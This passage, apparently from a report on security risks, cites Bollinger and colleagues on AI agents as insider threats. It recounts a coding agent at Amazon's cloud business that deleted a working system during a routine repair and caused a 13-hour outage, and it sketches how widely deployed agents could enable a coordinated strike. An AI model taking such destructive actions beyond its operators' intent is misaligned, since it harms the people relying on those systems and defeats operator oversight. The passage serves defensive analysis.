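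Bollinger and colleagues also describe a danger that statistics about intruders do not cover. An AI agent that an organization installs for legitimate work might go beyond what its operators intended. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that received a routine repair task in December 2025, deleted a working system to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. Such an agent does not have to break in, and its presence would not alert defenders. If many utilities and banks gave AI agents this kind of access, a synchronized strike might need very little pre-positioning. The operators' best chance of preventing it would be to limit what the agents could do and watch how they used their permissions.
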